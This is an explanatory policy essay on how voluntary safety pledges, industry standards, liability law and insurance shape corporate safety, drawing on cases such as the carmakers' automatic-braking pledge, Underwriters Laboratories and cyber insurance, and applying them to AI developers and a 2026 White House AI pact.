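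Investors can sue if a company misled them and they lost money when the truth came out. They have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important. Courts often dismiss these cases because the statement was too vague. When the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard resigned in 2010 after breaching the company's code of conduct, shareholders argued that the code was misleading. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, reasoning that a code of conduct expresses a company's hopes and doesn't guarantee that everyone follows it.

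The case against Massey Energy, a coal company, differed mainly because the company had published specific figures that people could check. It reported its accident rates and told investors that its mines were safer than the industry average. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, shareholders alleged that the figures were false. A judge allowed the case to proceed, and the parties settled for $265 million.

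A company that sincerely meant to keep a promise and later changed its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. Anthropic, for instance, had warned from the start that it might revise its policy. A plaintiff would have a stronger case against a statement that was false when the company made it, such as a claim to have run a test it had skipped. In California, SB 53 partly fills this gap by penalising the broken promise, even if the company never lied.

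Deception law gives companies a reason to keep their own promises vague. "We take safety seriously" is almost impossible to disprove, but a firm that promises "outside experts test every model for two weeks before release" could be sued the first time the testers get only ten days. A shared standard helps because a firm that claims to meet it can't choose the wording. If the standard requires two weeks of testing, a firm that allows only ten days is making a false claim when it says it complies.

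### Industry custom and the two tugs without radios

Deception law protects people who relied on a statement, but an accident may hurt someone who never heard of the company's promises. That person would usually sue for negligence and have to show that the company failed to take the precautions a court expects of a reasonable firm. Courts often look at what other firms in the industry do, since a widely used precaution is likely to be practical and affordable.

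Custom is only evidence, however. In the leading American case, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a storm sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio. Other tugs on the route did, and they heard the storm warning and took shelter. The tugs' owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios.

In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. Common practice usually amounts to reasonable care, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so courts must have the final word. In a later case, Hand suggested that a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm the accident would do (B < P × L).

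Industries with a free-riding problem show why custom can't be decisive. Each of the five firms from earlier could spend $4 million on a safeguard but would get back only $2 million, so none of them buys it and the custom is to do without. Suppose that each safeguard would also cut the chance of an accident that does $1 billion of harm to the public from 2% to 1%. It would then prevent $10 million of expected harm for $4 million, so each firm is negligent under Hand's test. But if courts accepted custom as a complete defence, all five would escape liability because they had all neglected the same precaution.

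The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in 1992 that courts should trust custom more than Hand did, at least when the injured person was dealing with the firm. Customers can pay for more safety or go elsewhere, so custom probably reflects what both sides want. That reasoning is weaker for strangers, who can't bargain with the firm, and a catastrophic AI accident would mostly harm strangers.

A firm that falls short of its industry's custom is in a worse legal position than one that follows it. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant was badly cut when an ordinary glass shower door broke. New York's highest court allowed the jury to consider evidence that landlords had commonly used safety glass for years. The custom did not prove negligence by itself, but it showed that the danger was well known and the remedy practical.

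In the same way, an industry framework can affect firms that never joined it. If most AI developers adopted a certain test before release, someone harmed by another developer's model could ask why that developer had skipped the test. The plaintiff would first have to show that the practice was common and reasonably well defined. This would be easy to show for publishing safety frameworks, which the California and New York legislatures have called "an industry best practice". It would be much harder for the frameworks' contents, since developers choose different thresholds and safeguards.

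The body that writes a standard can be sued too. In 1984, a New Jersey man contracted HIV from a blood transfusion. The American Association of Blood Banks had resisted a screening test that might have identified the infected blood, and its members followed its advice. The state's highest court ruled in 1996 that the association had owed patients a duty of care, and upheld a verdict that found it 30% at fault. Other courts have held that trade associations owe no such duty. The founders of an AI standards body would have to consider that a weak standard could get the body sued.

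### Does a strict policy count against its author?

When a company sets itself stricter rules than its competitors, courts generally don't treat each lapse as negligence. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a woman was hurt when another member of the audience fell on her in the dark, and she argued that the opera house had not followed its own rules for ushers. New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule isn't negligence in itself, and isn't even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

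California gives defendants less protection than New York does. In 1968, its highest court let a jury consider a police department's own driving rules as evidence of how carefully an officer should have driven. The jury could still decide that the rules required more than reasonable care. An AI developer that broke its own safety rules might therefore face a jury in Los Angeles but not in New York.

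The main argument for New York's approach is that it avoids punishing firms for promising more than the law requires. If a developer promises ten tests where reasonable care requires six, and runs eight, it has still been more careful than it had to be. A court that held the missing two against it would encourage it to promise only six next time. Yet a firm's own rules are good evidence of what it knew. A company that wrote down that a model could be dangerous without a certain safeguard can hardly claim later that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

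A promise to check on others creates even less liability if the firm words it carefully. Workers at Wal-Mart's foreign suppliers sued the company for failing to enforce its code of conduct in their factories. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2009 because Wal-Mart had reserved the right to inspect the factories but had not promised to. The Bangladesh Accord, by contrast, was a contract that bound the brands that signed it to act.

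SB 53 might make it easier to prove in California that a developer was negligent. Courts there presume negligence when a defendant breaks a law and thereby causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. Because SB 53 legally requires developers to follow their own frameworks, an injured person could argue that breaking a framework creates this presumption. Only the Attorney General can seek the law's penalties, but SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under other laws. A developer would reply that the legislature chose transparency over liability. If the injured person won this argument, developers would have another reason to promise less.

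### Safe harbours for firms that pass an outside check

Some reformers want to reward firms that meet a good standard with protection in court, known as a safe harbour. Ohio has had one for cybersecurity since 2018. A company that suffers a data breach can defend itself against negligence claims by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If the framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

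For AI, the best-known proposal relies on independent verification organisations. The state would license private bodies to assess AI systems, and each would submit a plan explaining which risks it covers and how it measures them. A developer would choose one of these bodies, pay for an assessment and receive a certificate if it passed. The state would supervise the verifiers somewhat as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, and could withdraw the licence of a careless one. If someone sued over an injury, the certificate would count in the developer's favour.

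The most important choice in the design is how much a certificate should count in court. It could be one piece of evidence among others. It could create a rebuttable presumption of due care, so the injured person loses unless they can show that the developer was careless. Or it could be a complete defence. An early version of SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage.

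Supporters argue that jurors aren't equipped to judge whether a developer tested a model properly, and that expert verifiers could update their requirements faster than a legislature. Developers would also have a reason to seek an outside check even though no law requires one. Trout and colleagues want governments to recognise effective private standards in regulatory guidance and to reduce legal uncertainty more generally, which would also make AI risks easier to insure.

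Critics object that making certification a complete defence to liability removes a developer's reason to do more than the certificate requires. Suppose a certified developer discovers a safeguard that costs $4 million and would prevent $9 million of expected injuries. If it has to pay for those injuries, it will buy the safeguard. If the certificate protects it from every claim, it saves $4 million by doing nothing, and the victims bear the $9 million.

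Developers might also shop around for the most lenient verifier. Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) tested a remedy for a similar problem in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories cut their pollution. A verification scheme could likewise assign verifiers to developers, although most proposals let developers choose.

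Even honest verifiers are useful only if what they measure affects safety. Responsible Care's certificates had no discernible effect on accidents or pollution, so a safe harbour based on them would have protected chemical companies in court without making anyone safer. AI verifiers would start with less knowledge of what to measure than chemical auditors had, because nobody yet knows which tests best predict a catastrophe. If they all had to agree on common requirements, they would also need to avoid breaking competition law.

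A rebuttable presumption is the safer choice while verifiers have no track record. A careful developer would get most of the benefit, because few plaintiffs could prove it was negligent. But a court could still hold a certified company liable if it hid information from its verifier or ignored a cheap, available precaution that the verifier had not thought to require.

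## Do voluntary commitments delay or weaken public regulation?

Voluntary action can make a public rule less likely, later or weaker, an effect known as pre-emption by self-regulation. (This is unrelated to federal law overriding state law, which is also called pre-emption.) Voluntary action can also make a law easier to pass, as when California and the EU turned AI developers' existing practice into legal duties. The best-documented case is carmakers' promise to install automatic brakes. It put a basic system into nearly every new American car years before any rule required one, but it also gave the regulator a reason to refuse when campaigners asked for a rule.

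### Just enough to stop a campaign

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how firms can prevent a law without negotiating with anyone. People who want a law have to organise, raise money and lobby, so they will campaign only if the law would improve on what firms already do by more than the campaign costs. Firms can therefore prevent a campaign by voluntarily doing just enough beforehand that it is not worthwhile.

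Suppose a law would give the public safety worth 20, and a campaign certain to get it passed would cost them 8. If firms do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with 12. If firms voluntarily provide safety worth 12, the law would add only 8, which doesn't exceed the cost of the campaign, so nobody campaigns. In general, if the law is worth B and the campaign costs K, firms can prevent the campaign by providing safety worth B − K. They will do so if it costs them less than complying with the law would.

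The public is no worse off in this example, because it gets 12 either way. It can gain if the campaign might fail. With a 50% chance of success, campaigning is worth only 2 to the public (half of 20, minus 8). To pre-empt the campaign, firms now have to provide safety worth 4, because a 50% chance of winning the remaining 16 is worth 8, which is what the campaign costs. The public gets 4 for certain instead of an expected 2, though a law would have given it 20. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that pre-emption can leave both sides better off once lobbying costs are included.

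They also treated growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was more likely, and found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when membership grew. This supports the idea that firms respond to the threat of a law, but it doesn't show that the cuts prevented one.

Pre-emption is worse for society when many of the people a law would protect take no part in the campaign. Suppose the same law would also be worth 30 to people who don't know about the danger or aren't born yet. If the voluntary measures provide 60% of the law's benefit, these people get 18 instead of 30, and the firms have no reason to care. Protection against catastrophes is likely to have this problem.

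The public can also overestimate the value of voluntary measures. If people believe the measures are worth 12 when they are really worth 3, they give up a campaign that would have brought them 12. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) similarly cautions that any benefits depend on a genuine effort by firms and may be smaller than those of government regulation. Firms may also stop making that effort once the campaigners have disbanded, since organising again takes time and money.

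The model assumes that a law needs a campaign. Where a regulator is already prepared to act, voluntary measures may simply postpone a rule. Egorov and Harstad (2017) studied regulation, self-regulation and boycotts together in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

### Why one firm can rarely do it

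A law usually applies to a whole industry, so a single firm gets only part of the benefit of preventing it. Suppose a law would cost each of five firms 10, and safeguards costing 20 in total would stop the campaign for it. A firm that paid for all the safeguards would spend 20 to save 10. If the five firms split the cost equally, each would spend 4 to save 10.

This agreement may hold without penalties. If one firm refuses to pay its 4, the safeguards fall short, the campaign goes ahead and the firm loses 10. Free-riding is therefore less tempting than in the earlier five-firm example. But firms rarely know exactly how much will satisfy the public, and each may hope that the other four will do enough.

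Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary programmes reduce the demand for laws. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental regulation. The National Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists. They showed participants companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how much participants still wanted the government to act.

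Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, which is consistent with the model, since a law adds more when some firms have promised nothing. The result for activists is the most striking, because they should be the hardest to satisfy and campaigns depend on them.

These experiments measured what people wanted after learning about a programme. Outside the experiments, rival campaigners would also tell people that the programme was inadequate, and a legislature might ignore what the public wanted. The experiments show that pre-emption is possible, but they don't measure how many laws it has stopped.

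### Carmakers promise to fit automatic brakes

An automatic emergency braking system uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't react. In September 2015, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, challenged the industry to make such systems standard. Ten carmakers agreed at once.

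By March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market had made the commitment. NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers* (2016) estimated that this would make the brakes standard three years sooner than a formal rule could. IIHS expected those three years to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries.

The joint pledge was more precise than most. Each company had to fit the brakes to at least 95% of its new vehicles, in two stages based on vehicle weight, and report its progress every year.

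### The regulator turns down a rule

In January 2016, while the carmakers were still working out the details, three campaign groups petitioned NHTSA for a compulsory standard. They argued that the brakes were a mature technology and that nobody could enforce a voluntary promise. They also called the promise too weak. It left out one of the three technologies they wanted (extra braking force for drivers who press the pedal too gently) and set some tests at a lower level than NHTSA's own rating programme.

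Consumer Watchdog, one of the three, called the pledge a "secret agreement" to sell weakened versions of the technology. The charge of secrecy is partly unfair, because NHTSA put minutes of its meetings with the carmakers in a public docket and recorded a separate meeting with safety groups, including Consumer Watchdog. But campaigners did not attend the main negotiations. In November 2016, two of the groups and a former head of NHTSA sued the agency for missing its legal deadline to answer the petition.

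NHTSA refused the petition for an automatic emergency braking rule in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017) gives the pledge as part of the reason. NHTSA expected the pledge, its own safety ratings and those of outside groups to produce benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule, so it saw no evidence of a market failure that would justify one. It also said that new rules often take six to ten years to reach all new vehicles, and that an early standard might hold back a technology that was changing quickly. It left open the possibility of a later rule.

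This is an almost pure case of pre-emption, because the official who could have started a rule cited a voluntary promise as a reason not to. It is less clear that the carmakers intended this, since NHTSA itself had proposed the pledge four months before it received the petition.

### What the pledge achieved

Progress was uneven at first. NHTSA reported in the first annual update that only four of the 20 carmakers had made the brakes standard on more than half of their 2017 models. For 2018 models, ten companies had fitted them to most of their vehicles. Honda, for example, had equipped 980,000 of its 1.6 million, or 61%.

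Eventually all 20 carmakers kept the promise. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that every company met the target for lighter vehicles several years ago, and that Stellantis has now become the last to meet the second-stage target for heavier ones such as large pickups. A loophole in the second stage let companies count their light and heavy vehicles together, so a company that sold 96 light vehicles with automatic braking and four heavy ones without it would still have reached 96%. Stellantis, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan nevertheless fitted automatic braking to all their heavier vehicles.

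It is uncertain how much of this the pledge caused. NHTSA already told buyers in its ratings which cars had the brakes, and IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* were also promoting the brakes. Some carmakers would have installed them anyway. The pledge probably mattered most for the cheapest models and the last to get the brakes, whose buyers were least likely to pay extra for them.

### How much more the rule demands

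In November 2021, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, to write a braking rule. NHTSA issued it in May 2024. The rule is much stricter than the pledge, as the requirements described by IIHS and by Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, show:

| | Pledge of 2016 | Rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New vehicles up to 10,000 pounds | At least 95% of each company's | All |
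| A vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid a collision at up to 62 mph |
| Highest speed at which the brakes must engage | 25 mph, in the tests | 90 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness, and brake at up to 45 mph |
| Deadline for most carmakers | 2023 for lighter vehicles, 2026 for heavier ones | September 2029, which NHTSA proposes to move to September 2031 |

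Under the pledge, a car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph before hitting the one in front would pass. That slowdown is useful because it cuts the energy of the crash by 64%. But a car at 62 mph has about six times as much energy as one at 25 mph, and the pledge required no tests at such speeds and did not cover pedestrians. NHTSA estimates that each year the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries.

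Carmakers that had voluntarily made the pledge fought the rule. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider it. The agency made small changes in November 2024 but denied the other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The association's president called this "a disastrous decision" that would make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers. In January 2025, the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court paused the case the next month so the new Trump administration could review the rule.

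On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to give most carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its automatic emergency braking standard. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's head says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. The proposal is open for public comment, so the 2029 deadline stands for now. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that called the extension "an unnecessary delay". If NHTSA's estimate is right, two more years could lead to over 700 more deaths, although fewer if carmakers meet the standard early.

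### Did the pledge delay the rule?

If NHTSA had accepted the petition in January 2016 and taken the usual six to ten years, all new cars would have had to comply between 2022 and 2026. The current rule takes effect three to seven years later, or five to nine if NHTSA extends the deadline.

But the petitioners had asked for a weaker rule than the one NHTSA issued in 2024. All three technologies they wanted to require prevent collisions with other vehicles, not with pedestrians. A standard adopted in about 2019 would probably have resembled NHTSA's ratings at the time, and the agency might then have waited years before tightening it.

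Heavy trucks are a rough comparison. NHTSA accepted a petition for a rule on automatic brakes for them in October 2015, and the truck makers had made no such pledge. The agency still took until 2023 to propose that rule, within weeks of its proposal for cars and after Congress had ordered both. One comparison can't settle the matter, since trucks raise different engineering problems, but it suggests that the carmakers' pledge was not the main cause of the delay for cars.

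The pledge's larger drawback may have been its fixed, low target. Carmakers had no reason to improve the brakes once they had met the target, and systems that work at 25 mph can fail at 60. A compulsory standard can go out of date in the same way. IIHS did better with its ratings, which it could change without anyone's consent. It began testing pedestrian detection in 2019, later added tests at night, and in 2024 replaced its original vehicle test with one at higher speeds. Carmakers responded to the harder tests, and many current models perform far better than the pledge requires.

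### When voluntary practice helps a law

A voluntary practice can help a law's supporters by showing that the practice is possible and roughly what it costs. It can also provide wording for a legislature to copy and give some firms a commercial reason to support the law. A firm that already pays for a safeguard would pay nothing extra under a law requiring it, while a rival that has spent nothing would have to start paying.

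*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found in two experiments that announced changes in corporate practice can increase public support for legislation, though the effect depends on people's politics. This is compatible with Malhotra and colleagues' findings because these experiments measured support for laws that would require what companies were already doing, whereas Malhotra and colleagues asked about much stricter laws. People may think a company's practice is reasonable to require of everyone and, for the same reason, see less need for stricter laws.

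The braking case fits this pattern. By 2021 carmakers were already installing automatic brakes, so Congress could require them with little fear that they would prove impractical. Carmakers objected when the details of the rule went far beyond their promises.

AI laws have followed a similar course. SB 53 and the EU code require safety frameworks of the kind leading developers had already published, while New York dropped a stricter ban on unreasonably risky models from its RAISE Act. Existing practice may have made it possible to require frameworks and easier to resist the ban. But lobbying and the fear of driving companies away could also explain why New York dropped the ban, so the change doesn't prove that voluntary commitments pre-empted stricter regulation.

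### Is the White House pact a start or a substitute?

The same disagreement surrounds the pact that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, in which they promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Those who call it a start can point out that it had no deadlines at signing but gained some within ten weeks. It could also be a template for law, because a requirement for outside audits would be easier to write once six large developers had hired auditors.

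Those who call the pact a substitute for law can cite President Trump's view that AI firms should police themselves. The pact also suits a company that wants to avoid legislation, because politicians can say they have acted while the companies set the standards and choose the auditor.

Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models before the pact, and it still had passed none by early December 2026. The administration already preferred voluntary measures, as its June order on reviewing models showed. The pact is therefore more likely a result of the government's reluctance to regulate than the cause of it, though it could still prolong that reluctance.

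This effect may be weaker for the pact because Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, and the programmes that Malhotra and colleagues tested had the most effect when every company joined. But voters may not notice which companies are missing, since the signatories include most of the best-known American developers.

The carmakers' pledge was also a better substitute for a rule than the pact is. It had a numerical target and published tests, and the companies reported their results every year. NHTSA could have replaced it with a binding standard at any time without new powers from Congress. No federal agency has a similar general power over AI models.

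If officials cite the audits as a reason to reject a bill, as NHTSA cited the carmakers' pledge, that would be good evidence that the pact is displacing a law. A bill that made the audits compulsory for every large developer would be evidence against this. The six signatories would have some reason to support such a bill, because it would impose the same costs on Microsoft and Amazon. They would have less reason to support a bill that let the government set the tests or block a release, and they might challenge such a law in court, as the carmakers' lawsuit suggests.

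## How do insurers use shared standards and individual commitments?

An insurer can reward safety without waiting for a law, because it chooses whom to cover and what to charge. It also has a financial reason to do so, since it pays when a customer has an accident. Shared standards mainly help insurers sort applicants and settle disputes over claims. To set an accurate price, an insurer usually needs evidence about the particular firm, such as test results or an inspection. A firm's published promise is less useful than either, unless the insurer writes it into the contract.

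### From application to claim

An underwriter assesses applications for an insurer and decides whether to offer cover. The main danger is adverse selection, in which an insurer that charges everyone the same price attracts careless firms, because they gain most from insurance, and loses careful ones. Underwriters often rely on questionnaires, but Trout and colleagues note that applicants often answer these incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose. A certificate replaces many of the answers with an outside auditor's findings. Two applicants with the same certificate have also met the same requirements, which makes them easier to compare than two developers that each have their own safety policy.

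A recognised minimum also makes it harder for insurers to undercut each other on safety. Insurers have a free-riding problem of their own. If one insurer refuses to cover firms that don't use multi-factor authentication (a login that requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone), those firms can go to a rival that doesn't require it. Trout and colleagues think that an agreed minimum might have spread this safeguard much earlier and reduced the surge in ransomware claims in 2020 and 2021.

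The insurer then sets the price. For AI agents, Trout and colleagues propose starting with the expected loss, which is how often the system fails, multiplied by the cost of a failure and by how much the customer uses the system. The insurer adjusts this for the system's design, the customer's sector and the chance that many customers will have losses at once, then adds a profit margin. Suppose a customer's agent handles a million requests a year and makes a costly mistake once in 100,000, at an average cost of $20,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. An insurer that wants 20% of the premium as profit would charge $250,000, ignoring the other adjustments. A safeguard that halved the number of mistakes would save the customer $125,000 a year in premiums.

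A shared standard can define what counts as a mistake and how to test for it, so that an error rate of one in 100,000 means the same thing for every applicant. After a few years, insurers can also compare the claims of certified and uncertified customers. A company's promise to test its models thoroughly doesn't let insurers compare error rates or claims in this way.

An insurer can also attach conditions, such as requiring the customer to keep a safeguard running throughout the policy. A single firm's promise becomes more useful if the insurer copies it into the contract, because the firm can then no longer rewrite it without risking its cover. But the insurer has to negotiate the wording with each customer and find a way to check compliance, whereas a standard comes with the wording and auditors.

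Insurers may want to exclude losses caused by the AI model behind a customer's product, because one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers. To apply that exclusion, they must determine whether the model or the customer's own software was at fault, perhaps by running the same prompts on the model alone. This is often impossible without detailed logs, so the exclusion may work only if a standard requires customers to keep them.

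Finally, the insurer decides whether to pay a claim. In an article for the Cato Institute, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue explain that insurers commonly accept most answers on an application as true and investigate them only if the customer makes a claim. If the customer misstated something important that the insurer relied on, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. This is cheaper than checking every applicant, and it gives applicants a reason to be honest. However, an insurer could deliberately ask vague questions to give itself an excuse to refuse later.

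A standard leaves insurers and policyholders less to argue about. Trout and colleagues note that in cyber insurance, a lapsed or misrepresented certificate for the information-security standard ISO 27001 can lead to a dispute over cover. That dispute is fairly easy to settle, because the insurer can check whether the certificate was valid on the day of the attack.

### When an inspection is worth more than a certificate

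A certificate shows that a firm met a minimum standard, but the size of a possible loss also depends on what the firm does. Trout and colleagues compare an AI agent that trades shares for a broker with one that summarises documents inside a law firm. Both may be certified and use the same model with the same safeguards, but a mistake by the trading agent could cost far more.

Tests of the particular system can fill this gap. A performance evaluation measures how often the system fails in ordinary use, which gives the insurer a probability of failure. Red-teaming shows how bad a failure could get, which helps the insurer estimate the largest likely claim. Where several agents work together, testers can also corrupt one agent's output to see whether the error spreads. Unlike claims records, which describe older systems, these tests describe the current one. They are also more informative than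 a list of safeguards because they show how well the safeguards work.

Nuclear insurance has long relied on this kind of evidence. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, who inspect each power plant and give it a rating that affects its premium, according to Trout. Other insurers give discounts for different kinds of evidence:

| Insurance | What earns a lower premium | Size of the difference |
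|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Engineers' findings at the plant | Up to about 40% |
| Cyberattacks | Strong security at the firm, including tested safeguards and backups | Up to 25% |
| Malpractice by anaesthetists | Following shared practices drawn from past claims | 15–25% |
| Car theft | Fitting a tracking device | Often 20% |

The anaesthetists' case is the best argument here for a shared standard. Their professional society and malpractice insurers pooled confidential claims, studied what had gone wrong and recommended safer practices. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues call the project a major driver of this decline, but the project began only in the mid-1980s, so some of the improvement probably had other causes. No single hospital could have done the same work, because it would have seen too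 few deaths to find a pattern.

Inspections are expensive, so insurers reserve them for large policies. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits (maximum payouts) above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. A small company that uses an AI agent will therefore depend more on certificates, while a frontier developer seeking billions of dollars of cover could expect inspections.

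The distinction also depends on what the standard requires. If certification requires a set score on a test, the audit produces the numbers an underwriter needs. A firm can commission such tests itself, but it can then choose an easy test or publish only the good results. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to charge meaningfully less to customers that give evaluators deeper access.

### Insurers build a laboratory

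Electric lighting brought a new fire hazard to American cities in the late nineteenth century. Property insurers paid for the damage but had no good way to tell a safe lamp or cable from a dangerous one. In 1894 they helped found Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote standards for electrical equipment, tested products and put its mark on those that passed.

Every insurer needed the same information about a lamp, so a joint laboratory, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), kept them from free-riding on each other's tests. Insurers commonly used UL's mark to decide whether to accept a product, and shops and wholesalers came to expect it too. Insurers no longer fund UL, but it still tests and certifies products.

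No law required manufacturers to follow UL's standards, but many became binding indirectly. The National Fire Protection Association, which insurers also founded, writes the National Electrical Code. The code requires certain equipment to be certified by an approved laboratory such as UL, and state and local governments adopt the code as law. For instance, UL published a standard in 1996 for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit, and the code required such devices three years later.

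Government engineers estimated that these devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. American home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The drop doesn't show how many fires the devices prevented, because older homes often lack them, and wiring and appliances also changed in many other ways.

UL had an advantage that AI certifiers lack, because a lamp stays the same after it leaves the factory. An AI developer can change a product every week, and customers can connect it to new tools that nobody tested.

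### Grading a whole town

American property insurers also use shared standards to grade towns. The Insurance Services Office, an industry data and advisory company unrelated to the standards body ISO, scores fire protection on a scale from 0 to 105.5. The fire department accounts for up to 50 points, the water supply for up to 40 and emergency communications for up to 10. A town can earn up to 5.5 more for prevention work such as inspections and fire-safety education. A better score generally lowers premiums for the town's homes and businesses. This scoring system developed from one insurers introduced in 1915.

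A second schedule uses more than 1,200 pieces of data to grade how well a community adopts and enforces building codes. Insurers introduced it after Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, because poor enforcement of the existing code had made the damage worse and they needed to know whether builders were following the rules.

These schedules apply a shared standard to every town, but base each town's score on an inspection of its hydrants and fire engines. The score is a number rather than a pass or fail, so a town that already scores well still has a reason to improve. Trout and colleagues want a similar scale for AI agents, based on their safeguards, monitoring, test results and management.

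Trout and colleagues support their claim that the schedules work by citing a finding that up-to-date building codes save $11 for every $1 they cost. That is a good reason to adopt the codes, but it doesn't show how many towns did so because of the schedules.

### Can insurance make firms safer?

Insurance can also make customers less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. The $4 million safeguard in the negligence example prevents $10 million of expected harm by cutting the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. An uninsured firm that would have to pay for the accident would buy the safeguard. A fully insured firm has no financial reason to buy it if the insurer can't tell whether it did, because the premium stays the same. If the insurer can check and lowers the premium by $10 million in return, the firm will buy the safeguard.

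*Outsourcing regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can more than make up for moral hazard and sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. Insurers have detailed accident records, and those that misjudge risk lose out to competitors. Once a customer has paid, they also profit from every accident they prevent. A regulator often has to decide whether everyone must install a safeguard, whereas an insurer can offer a discount for it and let each firm decide whether it is worth the cost. The paper cites workers' compensation insurance, where basing premiums on a firm's own accident record appears to have made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

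Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this greatly overstates what insurers achieve. In the example, the watchful insurer only restored the caution that insurance had removed. They argue that insurers rarely do more than limit moral hazard in this way. One reason is that an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may soon lose that customer to a rival that can charge less because the risk has fallen.

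Trout accepts part of this criticism and tries to work out when insurance produces a net gain in safety. It can do so only if something was already making firms too careless. Suppose the firm in the example has assets of only $300 million. An accident would bankrupt it, so the safeguard reduces its expected losses by just $3 million, and it won't pay $4 million for it. If the law required the firm to insure against the full $1 billion, and the insurer could verify the safeguard, the $10 million discount would make the safeguard worth buying. The firm wouldn't buy that much insurance voluntarily, because most of the cover would be for losses it would never have to pay.

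Trout sees other causes of carelessness in frontier AI, including the race for market share and overconfident founders. Whether insurers correct them depends on several conditions:

| | Insurance is more likely to improve safety | Insurance is less likely to improve safety |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A few large firms | Consumers and many small firms |
| Risk | Rare, catastrophic accidents | Small, frequent losses, or crime |
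| Insurer | A specialist, or one that its customers own together | A general insurer, or the customer's own subsidiary |
| Competition between insurers | Little | Intense |
| Law | Clear liability, preferably without having to prove fault | Liability that good lawyers can avoid |

The last condition matters because a liability insurer loses money only if its customer has to pay, and hiring a lawyer is sometimes a cheaper way to prevent that than fixing the problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a Californian report, argues that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they do unless they are liable for it. A safe harbour that protected certified developers from every claim would therefore remove much of their reason to buy insurance.

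There is good evidence that the design of insurance matters. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied what happened to underground fuel tanks in Michigan when the state closed a fund that had paid to clean up leaks. Owners then had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks, and leaks fell by over 20%. The study compared private insurance with a public fund that did not price risk, so it doesn't show that insured owners were more careful than they would have been without insurance.

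### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, and it has disappointed many of its early supporters. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, write that the American government gathered experts in 2012 to help the market grow, hoping that insurers would learn which security measures worked and give discounts to firms that adopted them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to improve security.

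Most cyber insurers set prices by a customer's revenue and sector because assessing its computer systems was too difficult. They asked dozens of questions, but even truthful answers could mislead them. For example, a company that said it used multi-factor authentication might have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers also struggled to collect useful data because firms hid many incidents and attackers kept changing their methods. Some insurers may avoid detailed investigations because someone suing their customer could use the findings.

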